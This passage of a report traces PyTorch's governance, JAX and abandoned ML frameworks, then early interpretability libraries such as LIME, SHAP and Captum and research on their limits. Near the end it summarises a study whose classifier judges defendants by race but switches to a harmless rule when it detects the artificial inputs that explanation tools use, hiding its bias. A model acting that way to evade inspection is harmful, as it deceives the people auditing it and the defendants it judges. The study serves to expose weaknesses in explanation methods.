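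Unlike other chip makers, Nvidia contributed less after the transfer, although it had joined the board. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia had little to fear from Meta even before the transfer, because most PyTorch users already ran it on Nvidia's chips. Board seats do not seem to explain the overall increase in contributions, which came mainly from chip makers that were not on the first board. Microsoft and Amazon had seats from the start and did not contribute more.

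The study examines only one transfer, and no group of PyTorch contributors was entirely unaffected by it. Meta also chose when to give up control, so the decline in its own contributions may have had other causes. The comparison with TensorFlow cannot rule out causes specific to PyTorch, such as improvements to the software itself. PyTorch's developers had been making it easier to support new chips, and PyTorch 2 came out in the middle of the months that Yue and Nagle count as "after" the transfer. Chip makers' activity was already rising in the spring of 2022, which fits the hold-up theory, but better software could also have contributed. The study counts code changes regardless of their value, and does not measure whether PyTorch improved or gained users.

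Meta also kept some practical control after the transfer. Yue and Nagle, citing the project's documentation, write that in July 2024 still only Meta employees could merge changes. Under the current governance rules, anyone who has contributed enough can receive write access.

### Companies that contribute and companies that don't

Rival companies were working on PyTorch long before the foundation existed. In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied PyTorch before its transfer, along with TensorFlow and Transformers, Hugging Face's library of ready-made models. In all three, the host company made about 80% of the changes and outside companies made about 20%. They also interviewed ten company developers, who described three kinds of collaboration. Some was strategic, as when a chip maker and the host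 worked together to make the framework run faster on a particular chip. Some was not strategic, as when an engineer fixed a bug that had got in the way. The rest was contract work that one company paid another to do.

The interviewees also described an imbalance of power, because the host could make decisions alone and might even change the licence. Hosts could control development too tightly or leave too much of it to outsiders.

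Companies contributed unevenly to PyTorch. By Yue and Nagle's count, Meta's employees made 52,851 changes to PyTorch and its companion projects from April 2020 to September 2023, and Nvidia's made 4,028. Quansight, a consultancy with only 22 contributors, made 3,703. OpenAI, which used PyTorch for its research, made 41, and Hugging Face, whose main library depends on PyTorch, made 12. OpenAI and Hugging Face helped PyTorch in other ways, such as by publishing models that ran on it, but they left nearly all the maintenance to others.

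From the project's start to 2024, about 21,000 PyTorch users without a known company opened issues, which report faults or ask for features. This group accounted for 32% of all issues but only 11% of the changes, while Meta's employees made 71% of the changes. The effects of feedback and corporate money are hard to separate here because most of the people who could act on the feedback were paid by a company.

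Companies say fairly openly what they expect from giving software away. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, studied 43 AI projects that companies had donated to the Linux Foundation. The companies hoped that sharing control would help them attract outside contributors, spend less on development, and influence industry standards. The push to donate often began with individual developers. Osborne also quotes Mark Zuckerberg telling Meta's shareholders that PyTorch's popularity had "been very valuable for us", because Meta could easily use outside research written in it.

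### PyTorch in 2026

Chintala left Meta and PyTorch in November 2025. He had also stepped away in 2020 to work on robotics, but came back in 2022 when three other leaders left. In his farewell post, he writes that the team had since solved hard technical and organisational problems without him, and that many people could step in if any of its present leaders left. This is a real change from the early project, which depended heavily on him, though he is not a neutral judge of his successors. The project has kept up its pace so far, with three releases in the third quarter of 2026.

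In February 2026 the foundation had 33 member organisations, and Mark Collier, a founder of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack, became its executive director, according to PyTorch Foundation (2026). By December it hosted five projects besides PyTorch. DeepSpeed helps people train large models, vLLM runs trained models for many users at once, and Ray spreads work across machines. Helion is a language for writing fast GPU code, and Safetensors is a file format for storing models.

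In *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, Collier (2026) warns of a problem he saw at OpenStack, where companies that feared instability put off upgrades or kept private modifications, and their versions gradually drifted apart. He also worries that PyTorch could come to favour one maker's chips without anyone intending it.

Chip makers are still investing in PyTorch. At the foundation's conference in October 2026, which drew more than 3,500 people, Google and Meta presented software for running PyTorch directly on Google's TPUs, and Amazon released a public test version of similar software for its Trainium chips. IBM and AMD also described similar work (PyTorch Foundation, *PyTorch Conference North America 2026*, 2026). Google has its own frameworks, so its work on PyTorch is a strong sign that customers expect PyTorch support.

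Published estimates of PyTorch's adoption range from 63% to over 90%, largely because they count different things. Meta gives 63% for "training models" and 70% for "AI research implementations". The first matches the Linux Foundation's figure for adoption in model training and is probably the same statistic. The second is close to one that Yue and Nagle take from the website Papers with Code, which covers only machine-learning papers with published code. Chintala gives more than 90% for "adoption in AI", without a source or definition. None of these figures shows what share of finished products run on PyTorch.

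Activity counts are also hard to compare. In 2018, Facebook reported that Caffe2 made 200 trillion predictions a day. In 2025, Meta reported 5 trillion a day from PyTorch. Meta's use of AI has surely not shrunk by a factor of 40, so the two figures must measure different things.

### Who pays without getting control

Facebook paid for work that volunteers would probably not have done, such as support for running models on phones, faster CPU code and repeated attempts at a compiler. In exchange, researchers waited several years for a major improvement to their daily work, and outside maintainers could not merge their own changes. The project also came to depend heavily on one company.

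Since the transfer, companies have kept paying for PyTorch even though they don't own it and can't buy technical control. Meta pays because its products run on it. Chip makers pay because customers are less likely to buy a chip that PyTorch does not support. Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computers that run PyTorch, help Meta and several chip makers supply the machines that test each change. As with scikit-learn, companies that only use PyTorch have the least reason to pay, but some do. Shopify, an online-shopping company, became a Platinum member of the foundation in July 2026, according to PyTorch's website.

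Interpretability libraries have no obvious equivalent of the chip makers. The closest might be a company that publishes open models and wants researchers to study them, or one that rents out access to models' activations. Such a company would have a reason to make its own product work with a popular library, but less reason to maintain the rest of the library. Most other users are like the app developers, who contributed no more after the transfer than before.

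An AI company that relied on a library for its own safety checks would have a stronger reason to pay for all of it, as Facebook did for PyTorch. The company would probably want the library to suit its own models and systems first, so outside researchers might wait years for the features they need.

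## JAX, and the frameworks that were abandoned, 2007 to 2026

About 80% of the papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference that named a framework used PyTorch, according to a count that Ba Alawi cites. TensorFlow, JAX and all the others shared the rest. Theano, Chainer, Microsoft's CNTK and Google's Swift for TensorFlow had already ended, and MXNet, which Amazon supported, ended that year. Yet Google, which released JAX in 2018, now uses it in building its Gemini models, and Anthropic uses it in running Claude.

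Most of these frameworks had a rich company behind them, and several had features that rivals later copied, so money and clever design alone can't explain which ones lasted.

### Three ways to transform a function

A JAX user writes an ordinary numerical function in Python, and JAX makes new functions from it. Take a model with a single weight `w` that predicts `w * x`. The function below measures its error on one example, whose correct answer is `y`, and `grad` turns it into a function that calculates the derivative with respect to `w`:

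```
import jax
import jax.numpy as jnp

def loss(w, x, y):
    return (w * x - y) ** 2

slope = jax.grad(loss)
slope(2.0, 3.0, 5.0)          # 6.0
```

Here the model predicts 6 when the answer is 5. The derivative, 2(wx − y)x, is 6. Because it is positive, a slightly smaller weight would reduce the error.

Training needs this calculation for many examples at once. `vmap` converts a function of one example into a function of a whole batch, and `jit` compiles the result:

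```
slopes = jax.vmap(slope, in_axes=(None, 0, 0))
fast_slopes = jax.jit(slopes)

xs = jnp.array([3.0, 1.0, 2.0])
ys = jnp.array([5.0, 4.0, 4.0])
fast_slopes(2.0, xs, ys)      # [6., -4., 0.]
```

`None` makes every example share one weight, and each `0` marks an array to split into separate examples. The user could also have written all three steps in one line, as `jit(vmap(grad(loss), ...))`. The `loss` function contains no code for derivatives, batching or compilation.

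JAX's *Quickstart* times a similar case, multiplying ten lists of numbers by the same table. A plain Python loop took 436 microseconds, a version with `vmap` and `jit` took 43.9, and a version rewritten by hand took 34.4. The loop was not compiled, so some of the tenfold gain came from `jit`, but the user got close to the speed of the handwritten version without writing it.

### Why the functions have to be pure

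The first time a program calls a compiled function, JAX replaces the input numbers with placeholders called tracers, which have a shape and a data type but no value. Python runs the function once, JAX records the operations on the tracers, and Google's XLA compiler turns the record into fast code. Later calls with inputs of the same shape and type use that code without running the Python function again.

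Anything the function does besides calculating its result can therefore be skipped. JAX's *The Sharp Bits* gives the example of a function that prints a message on the first call but may not on the second. JAX's transformations work reliably only on pure functions, which receive all their inputs as arguments, return all their results, and change nothing else.

This rule gets in the way of the commonest operation in interpretability research, which is saving an activation for later:

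```
saved = []

@jax.jit
def layer(x):
    h = jnp.sin(x)
    saved.append(h)           # a side effect
    return h * 2

layer(1.0)
layer(2.0)
```

The same code would save two activations in eager PyTorch, but in JAX `saved` contains one tracer and no numbers. To get the values, the researcher has to return `h` along with the result, and any function that calls `layer` then has to pass it on. Some add-on libraries can collect such values automatically, and JAX has a print command that works in compiled code. A researcher can also switch compilation off and use Python's normal debugger, but the code then runs more slowly.

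Newcomers have other habits to unlearn. JAX arrays never change, so `x[0] = 10` raises an error, and the user must write `x.at[0].set(10)`, which returns an altered copy. A compiled function can't pick out the negative numbers in an array in the usual way, because the size of the result depends on the data. To generate random numbers, the user must pass in a key. The same key always gives the same numbers, so the user must split it to get new ones. This is tedious, but passing in a new key each time avoids the repeated noise of TensorFlow 2's converted functions.

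### From a Harvard library to DeepMind

JAX grew out of Autograd, a library for differentiating ordinary NumPy code that Dougal Maclaurin, David Duvenaud, Matthew Johnson and Ryan Adams wrote in a research group at Harvard. PyTorch is less closely related to Autograd. PyTorch's developers called their own differentiation engine `torch.autograd` because they thought "autograd" was the general term, and Chintala recalls that they later had to apologise to Johnson's team.

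Frostig, Johnson and Leary, at Google, described the first version of JAX in *Compiling machine learning programs via high-level tracing* (2018). They had noticed that machine-learning programs do most of their computing in large pure functions, while the surrounding Python code handles the control flow. A researcher could mark the pure functions for compilation and leave the rest of the program unchanged. They conceded that marking functions by hand would be hard for non-experts, but it benefited experts immediately.

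JAX's early appeal was that researchers could write code that looked like NumPy and get the speed of compiled code. On three small optimisation problems, the compiled code ran 114, 153 and 3 times as fast as plain Python. In a test on an image network, it was about as fast as TensorFlow, taking 41.8 milliseconds per training step on a GPU compared with 40.2. An early README file describes JAX as a research project, "not an official Google product", and warns of bugs.

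Budden and Hessel (2020), in *Using JAX to accelerate our research*, report that researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had widely adopted JAX over the previous year. They liked being able to combine transformations, for example to calculate a separate gradient for each training example, which some methods of protecting private data require. They could also move an experiment to many chips without being experts in high-performance computing. DeepMind's engineers released their additions as small, independent libraries, so a researcher could use one without the others.

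One of these libraries, Haiku, provides a way to define a neural network's layers, because JAX itself has no standard one. A network's parameters change during training, which is awkward to express with pure functions. Haiku lets researchers write layers as objects that appear to hold their own parameters, then converts the network into two pure functions, one that creates the parameters and one that takes them as an input. By late 2020, hundreds of researchers at DeepMind and Google were using it. DeepMind's engineers had deliberately kept it similar to their existing TensorFlow library, which made switching easier.

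Other groups solved the same problem differently. Google's Brain team wrote Flax, and Patrick Kidger, then a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote Equinox, which treats a whole model as a structured collection of arrays that can be passed directly to a pure function. A directory on Ecosyste.ms also lists Objax, Elegy and Trax. Since 2023 DeepMind has recommended Flax rather than Haiku for new projects, even though Haiku had hundreds of users inside the company. A newer version of Flax, NNX, lets a model hold its parameters as an ordinary Python object. Iyer and Kilaru (2025) say in *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* that this suits people coming from other frameworks and makes "surgery" on a model easier.

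These choices make more work for interpretability developers. Nearly every PyTorch network uses the same base class, which has a built-in way to attach hooks. A JAX tool has to support Haiku, Flax and Equinox separately, or work with only one of them.

### A few very large users

Iyer and Kilaru, who work at Google, name Anthropic, xAI and Apple among the companies that use JAX as one of their tools for building large models. Google stands to benefit from such a list, but independent sources support some of it. Lockwood (2025) notes in *JAX* that xAI disclosed using JAX to train Grok-1, and Willison (2025) points out that code examples in an Anthropic incident report show JAX in the software that serves Claude.

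That report also shows how much can depend on a tool that few researchers use. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. In 2025 a hidden fault in the XLA compiler for TPUs affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, according to InfoQ (2025). Counting conference papers would not reveal that so many people's answers passed through this software.

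JAX owes much of this position to the TPU. Google designs the chip and its software together, and Gupta and Krishnan (2025), two Google engineers, say the latest generation powers Gemini. XLA works best when it receives a large computation with fixed shapes, which a pure function provides. A company that rents thousands of TPUs can afford specialists who know JAX, because even a small gain in speed saves more than their salaries. A student with one Nvidia GPU benefits less from JAX and finds more published code in PyTorch.

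Google's engineers have also tried to let customers use TPUs without learning JAX. Their earlier software, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. It compiled slowly, had no eager mode and required intrusive changes to users' code, according to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026). Google is developing a replacement, TorchTPU, with Meta. TorchTPU runs PyTorch eagerly on TPUs, and often a user only needs to change the device name from "cuda" (an Nvidia GPU) to "tpu". The developers checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face run without further changes, although reaching full speed may take more work. Some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use TorchTPU in production.

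Google now also sells TPUs to outside companies, and some run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Google presumably built TorchTPU because too few of these customers were willing to switch to JAX. If TorchTPU becomes as fast as JAX on TPUs, new customers will have little reason to learn JAX as well as PyTorch. Google's own researchers are less likely to switch from JAX, because they have years of JAX code and colleagues who know it.

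### Five frameworks that ended

Theano began in 2007 at the University of Montreal, in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory, which funded it largely with public research grants. A user described a formula, and Theano worked out its derivatives and compiled it for a GPU, years before TensorFlow did the same. Like TensorFlow 1, it used a static graph, and large graphs could take a long time to compile. In September 2017 Bengio announced that the laboratory would stop developing it. By then industry was supporting several good alternatives, and trying to keep an old code base competitive with them was getting in the way of research. Statisticians whose modelling package, PyMC, relied on Theano continued to maintain a version of it. That version's descendant, PyTensor, can produce JAX code.

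Preferred Networks paid for Chainer and used it for its own research. Chainer's eager execution inspired PyTorch, and the framework could also handle very large jobs. In 2017 the company used it to train a standard image network in 15 minutes on 1,024 GPUs. Chainer in turn adopted PyTorch's way of defining layers and some of its improvements to differentiation, until, in Chintala's words, the two designs "converged to look the same". A small company then had little reason to maintain a framework so similar to one that Facebook was already paying for. In December 2019 Preferred Networks announced that it would move its research to PyTorch. It still maintains CuPy, a part of Chainer that runs NumPy-style code on GPUs and is useful on its own.

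Microsoft built CNTK mainly for speech recognition, and it was fast at training the networks speech researchers used, especially across many machines. At first users had to describe networks in a special configuration language. CNTK got a full Python interface only in 2016, when TensorFlow was already popular. Microsoft published the last main release in 2019. A year later it took over maintenance of the Windows version of PyTorch, so it kept funding framework development after giving up its own.

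MXNet came from university researchers, and Amazon chose it as its preferred framework in 2016. It used memory efficiently, supported several programming languages, and let users mix eager execution with compiled graphs. In 2017 it joined the Apache Software Foundation, a neutral home for open-source projects, five years before PyTorch moved to a neutral foundation. As MXNet's users left for PyTorch, Amazon put more of its effort into PyTorch too. The Apache Software Foundation retired MXNet in 2023 after development dwindled.

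Google funded Swift for TensorFlow and presented it in 2018. Chris Lattner, who had created the Swift language at Apple, led the project. It aimed to build differentiation into the language, so that the compiler could catch mistakes before a program ran and produce fast code from a program that read like eager execution. Google closed the project in early 2021. It gave no detailed explanation, but Lattner had left a year earlier, and few researchers had moved to a language with far fewer scientific libraries than Python.

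JAX is a useful comparison with Swift for TensorFlow because Google developed both at the same time. Both used XLA and could differentiate code that looked like ordinary mathematics. Researchers had to write pure functions for JAX, but they could keep using Python and NumPy and try it on one function in an existing program. To use Swift for TensorFlow, they had to start again in another language. JAX also began with users from Autograd, so the choice of language may not fully explain the difference in adoption.

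### Why maintainers say they stopped

Famous frameworks may end in unusual ways, so a larger sample is useful. In *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, Coelho and Valente (2017) started with the 5,000 most-starred projects on GitHub and looked for those with no code changes in a year or a notice that development had stopped. To find out why, they asked the developers and read the notices. They excluded projects that the developers considered finished or planned to revive, which left 104 failures.

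| Reason | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor took its place | 27 |
| No longer useful | 20 |
| Main contributor lacked time | 18 |
| Main contributor lost interest | 18 |
| Built on outdated technology | 14 |
| Code too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Conflicts among developers | 3 |
| Legal problems | 2 |
| Bought by a company | 1 |

Six projects gave more than one reason, so the figures add up to 110. The competitor was often the company that controlled the platform (Google in seven cases and Apple in five). This is a danger for any tool that adds a missing feature to somebody else's system, as interpretability libraries do. For instance, PyTorch's developers could give PyTorch a better built-in way to record activations.

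Lack of time and loss of interest together account for 36 cases, more than competition does. A company can prevent some of these by paying a second maintainer, which is probably why none of the company-backed frameworks ended just because one person got busy. Of the 118 developers who answered the survey, 82 had received no funding. But Coelho and Valente did not ask the developers of surviving projects about money, so the figure does not show that funding would have saved the failed ones. The developers also reported the reasons themselves, and it may be easier to blame a competitor such as Google than to admit losing interest.

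The failed projects had fewer signs of organised maintenance. Only 16% had written guidelines for contributors, compared with 72% of the 104 most popular projects, and 27% ran automatic tests through a common service, compared with 68%. In a random sample of projects, which is a fairer comparison, 32% had guidelines and 45% ran such tests. Some of the gap between failed and popular projects may be a result of success, because popular projects attract more contributors and so have more need of guidelines.

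Of 348 projects that had almost stopped, 182 stopped completely the next year and only 35 clearly recovered. Fourteen of those 35 had found new core developers. Coelho and Valente read discussions from the failed projects and found volunteers offering to help in five of them, but the owners ignored or declined every offer. Forks rarely replaced a dead project either, so Theano, which continues as PyTensor, is an exception.

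The study covers mostly small libraries, many of them for websites and phones, and it predates the end of all five frameworks. Scientific software may differ, because a student who writes a package for a thesis is likely to lose interest once the thesis is done. Even so, Theano, Chainer, CNTK and MXNet clearly belong in the largest category. They still worked when their sponsors gave up on them, but a competitor had replaced them for most uses.

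### What sponsors need

Preferred Networks, Microsoft and Amazon needed a good framework, but not necessarily their own. Once PyTorch met that need, paying for a separate one was hard to justify, however well designed. Google kept paying for JAX because for years PyTorch did not work well on its chips. Sponsorship therefore seems safest when the sponsor's own work depends on a tool and nothing else can do the job. By 2019, Preferred Networks' work depended on Chainer, but PyTorch could do the same job.

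MXNet also shows that neutral governance can't make companies need a framework, though a foundation can reassure them, as PyTorch's probably did for chip makers.

Good ideas outlasted several of the projects that introduced them. PyTorch still uses Chainer's approach to differentiation, and it has also added its own versions of `grad` and `vmap`, modelled on JAX's. Such copying helps users but does little for the original maintainers, because a rival with more users can copy a feature faster than a small project can attract those users.

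These risks apply both to an interpretability library and to the framework it depends on. Lucid, an early library for visualising image networks, was built on TensorFlow 1 and could not easily be moved to TensorFlow 2. A library that relies on PyTorch's hooks has a safer framework today, but it can't inspect a model that runs only in JAX, which some of the largest laboratories use for the models they most need to understand.

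## The first interpretability libraries, 2016 to 2022: wide use and doubtful understanding

LIME, from 2016, and SHAP, from 2017, were the first interpretability libraries to reach a large audience. Facebook released Captum, a library for PyTorch models, in 2019. All three mainly provide attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Companies have used them for years, so they are the best test so far of whether wide use makes an interpretability tool trustworthy.

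### A simple model around one prediction

LIME uses only a model's inputs and outputs. To explain why a classifier put a message in one category, it makes many copies of the message with some words removed at random and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original, because the linear model only has to be accurate near that message. Each word's coefficient is its score. A large positive score means that copies containing the word tended to get a higher probability for that category.

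Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented LIME as a way to decide whether to trust a model. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a random forest of 500 trees that sorted newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 92.4% accuracy on test messages. LIME showed that the forest relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. The test messages had the same headers, so the accuracy figure could not reveal the problem.

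Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, but only three did after seeing LIME's explanations, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The task was easy in one respect, because anyone can recognise snow.

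LIME's scores can also change between runs because LIME removes words at random, and they depend on how close a copy must be to count as a neighbour. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction.

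Suppose a lender's model estimates that an average borrower has a 10% risk of default and that one applicant has a 40% risk. The model uses three features: missed payments, debt and income. SHAP first estimates what the model would predict if it knew only some of them. It keeps the applicant's values for those features, fills in the rest with values from past borrowers, and averages the predictions. With invented figures:

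| Features known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Missed payments | 22% |
| Debt | 16% |
| Income | 13% |
| Missed payments and debt | 34% |
| Missed payments and income | 25% |
| Debt and income | 19% |
| All three | 40% |

Debt adds 6 points if the model knows nothing else, but 12 points if it already knows about the missed payments. A feature's contribution therefore depends on when the model learns it, and there are six possible orders:

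| Order | Missed payments | Debt | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, debt, income | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Missed payments, income, debt | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Debt, missed payments, income | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Debt, income, missed payments | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| Income, missed payments, debt | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Income, debt, missed payments | 21 | 6 | 3 |
| **Average** | **16** | **10** | **4** |

The averages in the last row are the Shapley values. They add up to 30 points, exactly the gap between 10% and 40%.

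*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proved that, within a broad family of attribution methods that includes LIME, only SHAP's way of dividing a prediction among features has three desirable properties: the scores add up to the prediction's difference from the average, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof gave SHAP a mathematical authority that LIME lacked, but it did not show that the scores measure what a user wants to know.

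Computing exact Shapley values takes eight averages for three features, but more than a billion for 30. This is too slow for most models, so SHAP's general-purpose version approximates the values by assuming that features are independent and the model is linear, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains. SHAP has a fast exact algorithm for models made of decision trees. Filling in values from other people also creates unlikely borrowers, such as someone with a tiny income and an enormous mortgage, so the scores depend partly on how the model treats these made-up people.

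### A short call that works on any model

A SHAP user can skip all of this. Given a trained `model` and a table of data `X`, three lines produce a chart:

```
explainer = shap.Explainer(model)
shap_values = explainer(X)
shap.plots.waterfall(shap_values[0])
```

The same lines of code work for scikit-learn models, several popular tree packages and language models, according to the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *shap*. The user learns one pattern and can apply it almost anywhere, as with scikit-learn's `fit` and `predict`. LIME and the general version of SHAP need only a function that returns predictions, so the user does not have to attach hooks or choose a layer. They are also fast enough for everyday work. *Interpreto* estimates that a typical attribution on a language model requires 10 to 100 runs of the model, which take seconds.

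Nobody has isolated the effect of this convenience on adoption. SHAP's `Explainer` object, which picks a suitable algorithm automatically, was not added until August 2020. Before then, users had to choose between `TreeExplainer`, `KernelExplainer` and others, although the code was nearly as short. SHAP also suited the tree models that many businesses already used on tables of customer and sales data, which may have mattered as much as the short code.

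Captum requires more of its users. It works only with PyTorch, and some of its methods need a baseline, an input that stands for "no information", such as an all-black image. Integrated gradients, one of its main methods, moves gradually from the baseline to the real input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way, so the scores depend on which baseline the user chooses.

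SHAP had about 7.5 million downloads a month in spring 2025 (ClickHouse's *shap*) and 12.3 million in 30 days by May 2026 (a Python package leaderboard's *shap*). Captum had 417,572 a month, according to an undated figure that Ecosyste.ms displayed in April 2026. Two other catalogues list about 60,000 a week for Captum in late 2025 (Cloudsmith's *captum*) and 108,000 a week in an undated count from a page stored in May 2026 (DepScope's *captum*).

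SHAP leads Captum by roughly 30 to 1 in downloads, but by only about 8 to 1 in the number of public repositories that depend on each library (2,706 against 322), which is a closer measure of adoption. Automated installations may account for some of the difference between the two ratios. By both measures, SHAP is far more widely used, even though Captum has the backing of a large company and PyTorch's name.

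### SHAP's missing year

Scott Lundberg began SHAP as a doctoral student at the University of Washington and later worked on it at Microsoft Research. He made about 38% of the project's code changes up to 2025. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list 19 releases in 2019, three in 2020, four in 2021 and one in 2022. After 16 June 2022 there were none for more than a year.

During that time NumPy, scikit-learn, TensorFlow and other packages that SHAP relied on kept changing. Users began to see warnings and errors, and a user named dsgibbons started a community fork, a separate copy where volunteers could fix problems. They replaced outdated calls to five packages, fixed failing tests and added support for a newer version of Python. The main project then merged their work and published it on 6 July 2023.

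SHAP's owner let the volunteers join the project, and three of them became some of its most active contributors. Most forks in Coelho and Valente's study of failed projects turned out worse. The SHAP fork had 26 stars when Good First Issue's *dsgibbons/shap* recorded it, so its star count did not show that a package with millions of downloads depended on it.

The neglect left a backlog, and by 2025, 952 of the 1,727 reports ever filed with the project were labelled "stale", which usually means that a report has gone unanswered for a long time. In March 2024 the maintainers were still asking for people to join them. They now also use AI. The notes for version 0.52.0, published in May 2026, credit Claude alongside two people for rewriting the code that connects SHAP's Python and C++ parts. The maintainers had added a policy on AI use to their contributor guide two months before that release,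 to which about 30 people contributed for the first time.

### Captum's owner and Lucid's framework

Captum has had paid engineers from the start, nearly all from Facebook, now Meta. Partly hidden email addresses in the public record suggest that the company's employees made more than 90% of the changes by the 30 busiest accounts. GitHub lists 637 proposed changes and shows none as merged, probably because employees bring changes in through an internal copy, as they did with PyTorch in its early years.

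This arrangement has kept Captum working, with about one release a year recently, but it also lets Meta decide which features to keep. Captum Insights, a web page for exploring explanations without much programming, lost support after version 0.8.0. The developers removed it in February 2026, which broke part of PyTorch's own beginner tutorial on Captum. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* directs anyone who wants the old code to version 0.8.0. No single company can drop features from SHAP, but for a year nobody published fixes for it.

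Lucid failed for a different reason. Chris Olah and other researchers at Google released it in 2018 to show what individual neurons in image networks respond to. Lucid started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to make a chosen neuron more active, until the image showed a pattern such as fur or the curve of a wheel. To do this, Lucid loaded a saved TensorFlow 1 graph, connected the adjustable image to the graph's input, and looked up the neuron by name.

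TensorFlow 2 made eager execution the default in 2019, and nobody rewrote Lucid to match. Lucid's tutorials ran in Colab, Google's online notebook service, which dropped TensorFlow 1 in 2022. By then the researchers who had used Lucid most had left Google, and many had moved from image networks to language models. A volunteer had written a PyTorch version called Lucent, so people could still use the technique.

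SHAP went through the same change with little trouble. One of its explainers supported TensorFlow 2 within weeks of its release, and an outside contributor improved the support in early 2020. Only two of SHAP's explainers used TensorFlow's internals, and the rest would have kept working without repair, whereas Lucid depended on those internals for everything. A library that needs only predictions is easier to maintain than one that reads activations, but it reveals less about how the model works.

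### Explanations of a scrambled network

Researchers first used many of Captum's methods to produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a prediction. For years they judged these maps largely by eye. If a network recognised a bird and the map outlined the bird, the map seemed right.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned parameters of Inception v3, a well-known image network, with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output. After each step they made new maps and measured their similarity to the originals. The randomised network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that depended on what it had learned should have changed completely.

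Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same maps after the researchers randomised the model's higher layers. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. With integrated gradients and some other methods, the scores changed but the maps still looked like the original object, partly because these methods multiply their scores by the image.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Several methods still gave maps that looked much like those from networks trained on the correct labels. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no trained network.

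Yona and Greenfeld later criticised the test's design in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), arguing that the choice of tasks influenced the results because any sensible map of an ordinary photograph would highlight the object. A map can also pass the test by changing when the network changes and still be wrong, but failing is a serious problem for anyone who uses a map to find out what a network has learned. Captum still includes both methods that failed most clearly, along with those that did better, and a newcomer can run any of them with similar code.

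### Data scientists who trusted the charts

Adebayo and colleagues tested the methods without involving users. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use either SHAP or InterpretML, a package whose models are simple enough to plot directly. The researchers had planted common faults in a table of people's incomes. For example, they changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as badly written software might do with missing values. The tools then showed a suspicious effect at exactly 38.

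Some participants noticed the oddity and found a reason to accept it. Others took the chart's existence as a sign that the model was sound. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. They concluded that participants over-trusted and misused both tools.

The participants were professionals, the people the libraries were designed for, although they were working with unfamiliar data and might have been more suspicious of their own company's figures. Better methods would not have solved the problem, because InterpretML's charts show exactly what its model computes and people still misread them. Studies of ordinary debuggers also found users who knew only the basic features, but a programmer who misuses a debugger can usually tell, because the program is still broken.

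Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), a study of who used explanations inside companies. Most of the organisations that used explanations did so to help their own engineers debug models. Few showed them to the people the models affected, such as loan applicants. Feature scores were the most common type of explanation, and Shapley values were a popular way to compute them.

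Organisations that agree to such interviews are probably more interested in explanations than most, so the study can't establish how common the practice was. But it found that some engineers who had not built the tools used them in their normal work and changed models because of the results. By 2020, attribution methods were in routine use in at least some companies, although data scientists in a controlled study could seldom describe the output correctly.

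### What later research found

The next studies gave stronger reasons for doubt. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) exploited the artificial inputs that both methods rely on. Its classifier judged real defendants by race alone but switched to a harmless rule whenever an input looked artificial. LIME's explanations then pointed to the harmless feature instead of race. SHAP was harder to fool but often gave misleading answers too. Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, was a co-author.

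Feature attributions can also mislead users when nobody designed the model to deceive them. A user may want to know how a prediction would respond to a change, such as whether a slightly higher income would lower the applicant's estimated risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who relies on SHAP or integrated gradients to answer such a question may do no better than guessing. The scores compare the applicant with an average or a baseline, so she can get the same scores from two models that respond to a higher income in opposite ways. Users who know exactly what they want to ask can often do better by changing the income and running the model again.

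Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Most had seen different methods give conflicting explanations. They had no principled way to choose between them, and often picked a favourite method or the explanation that fitted their intuition.

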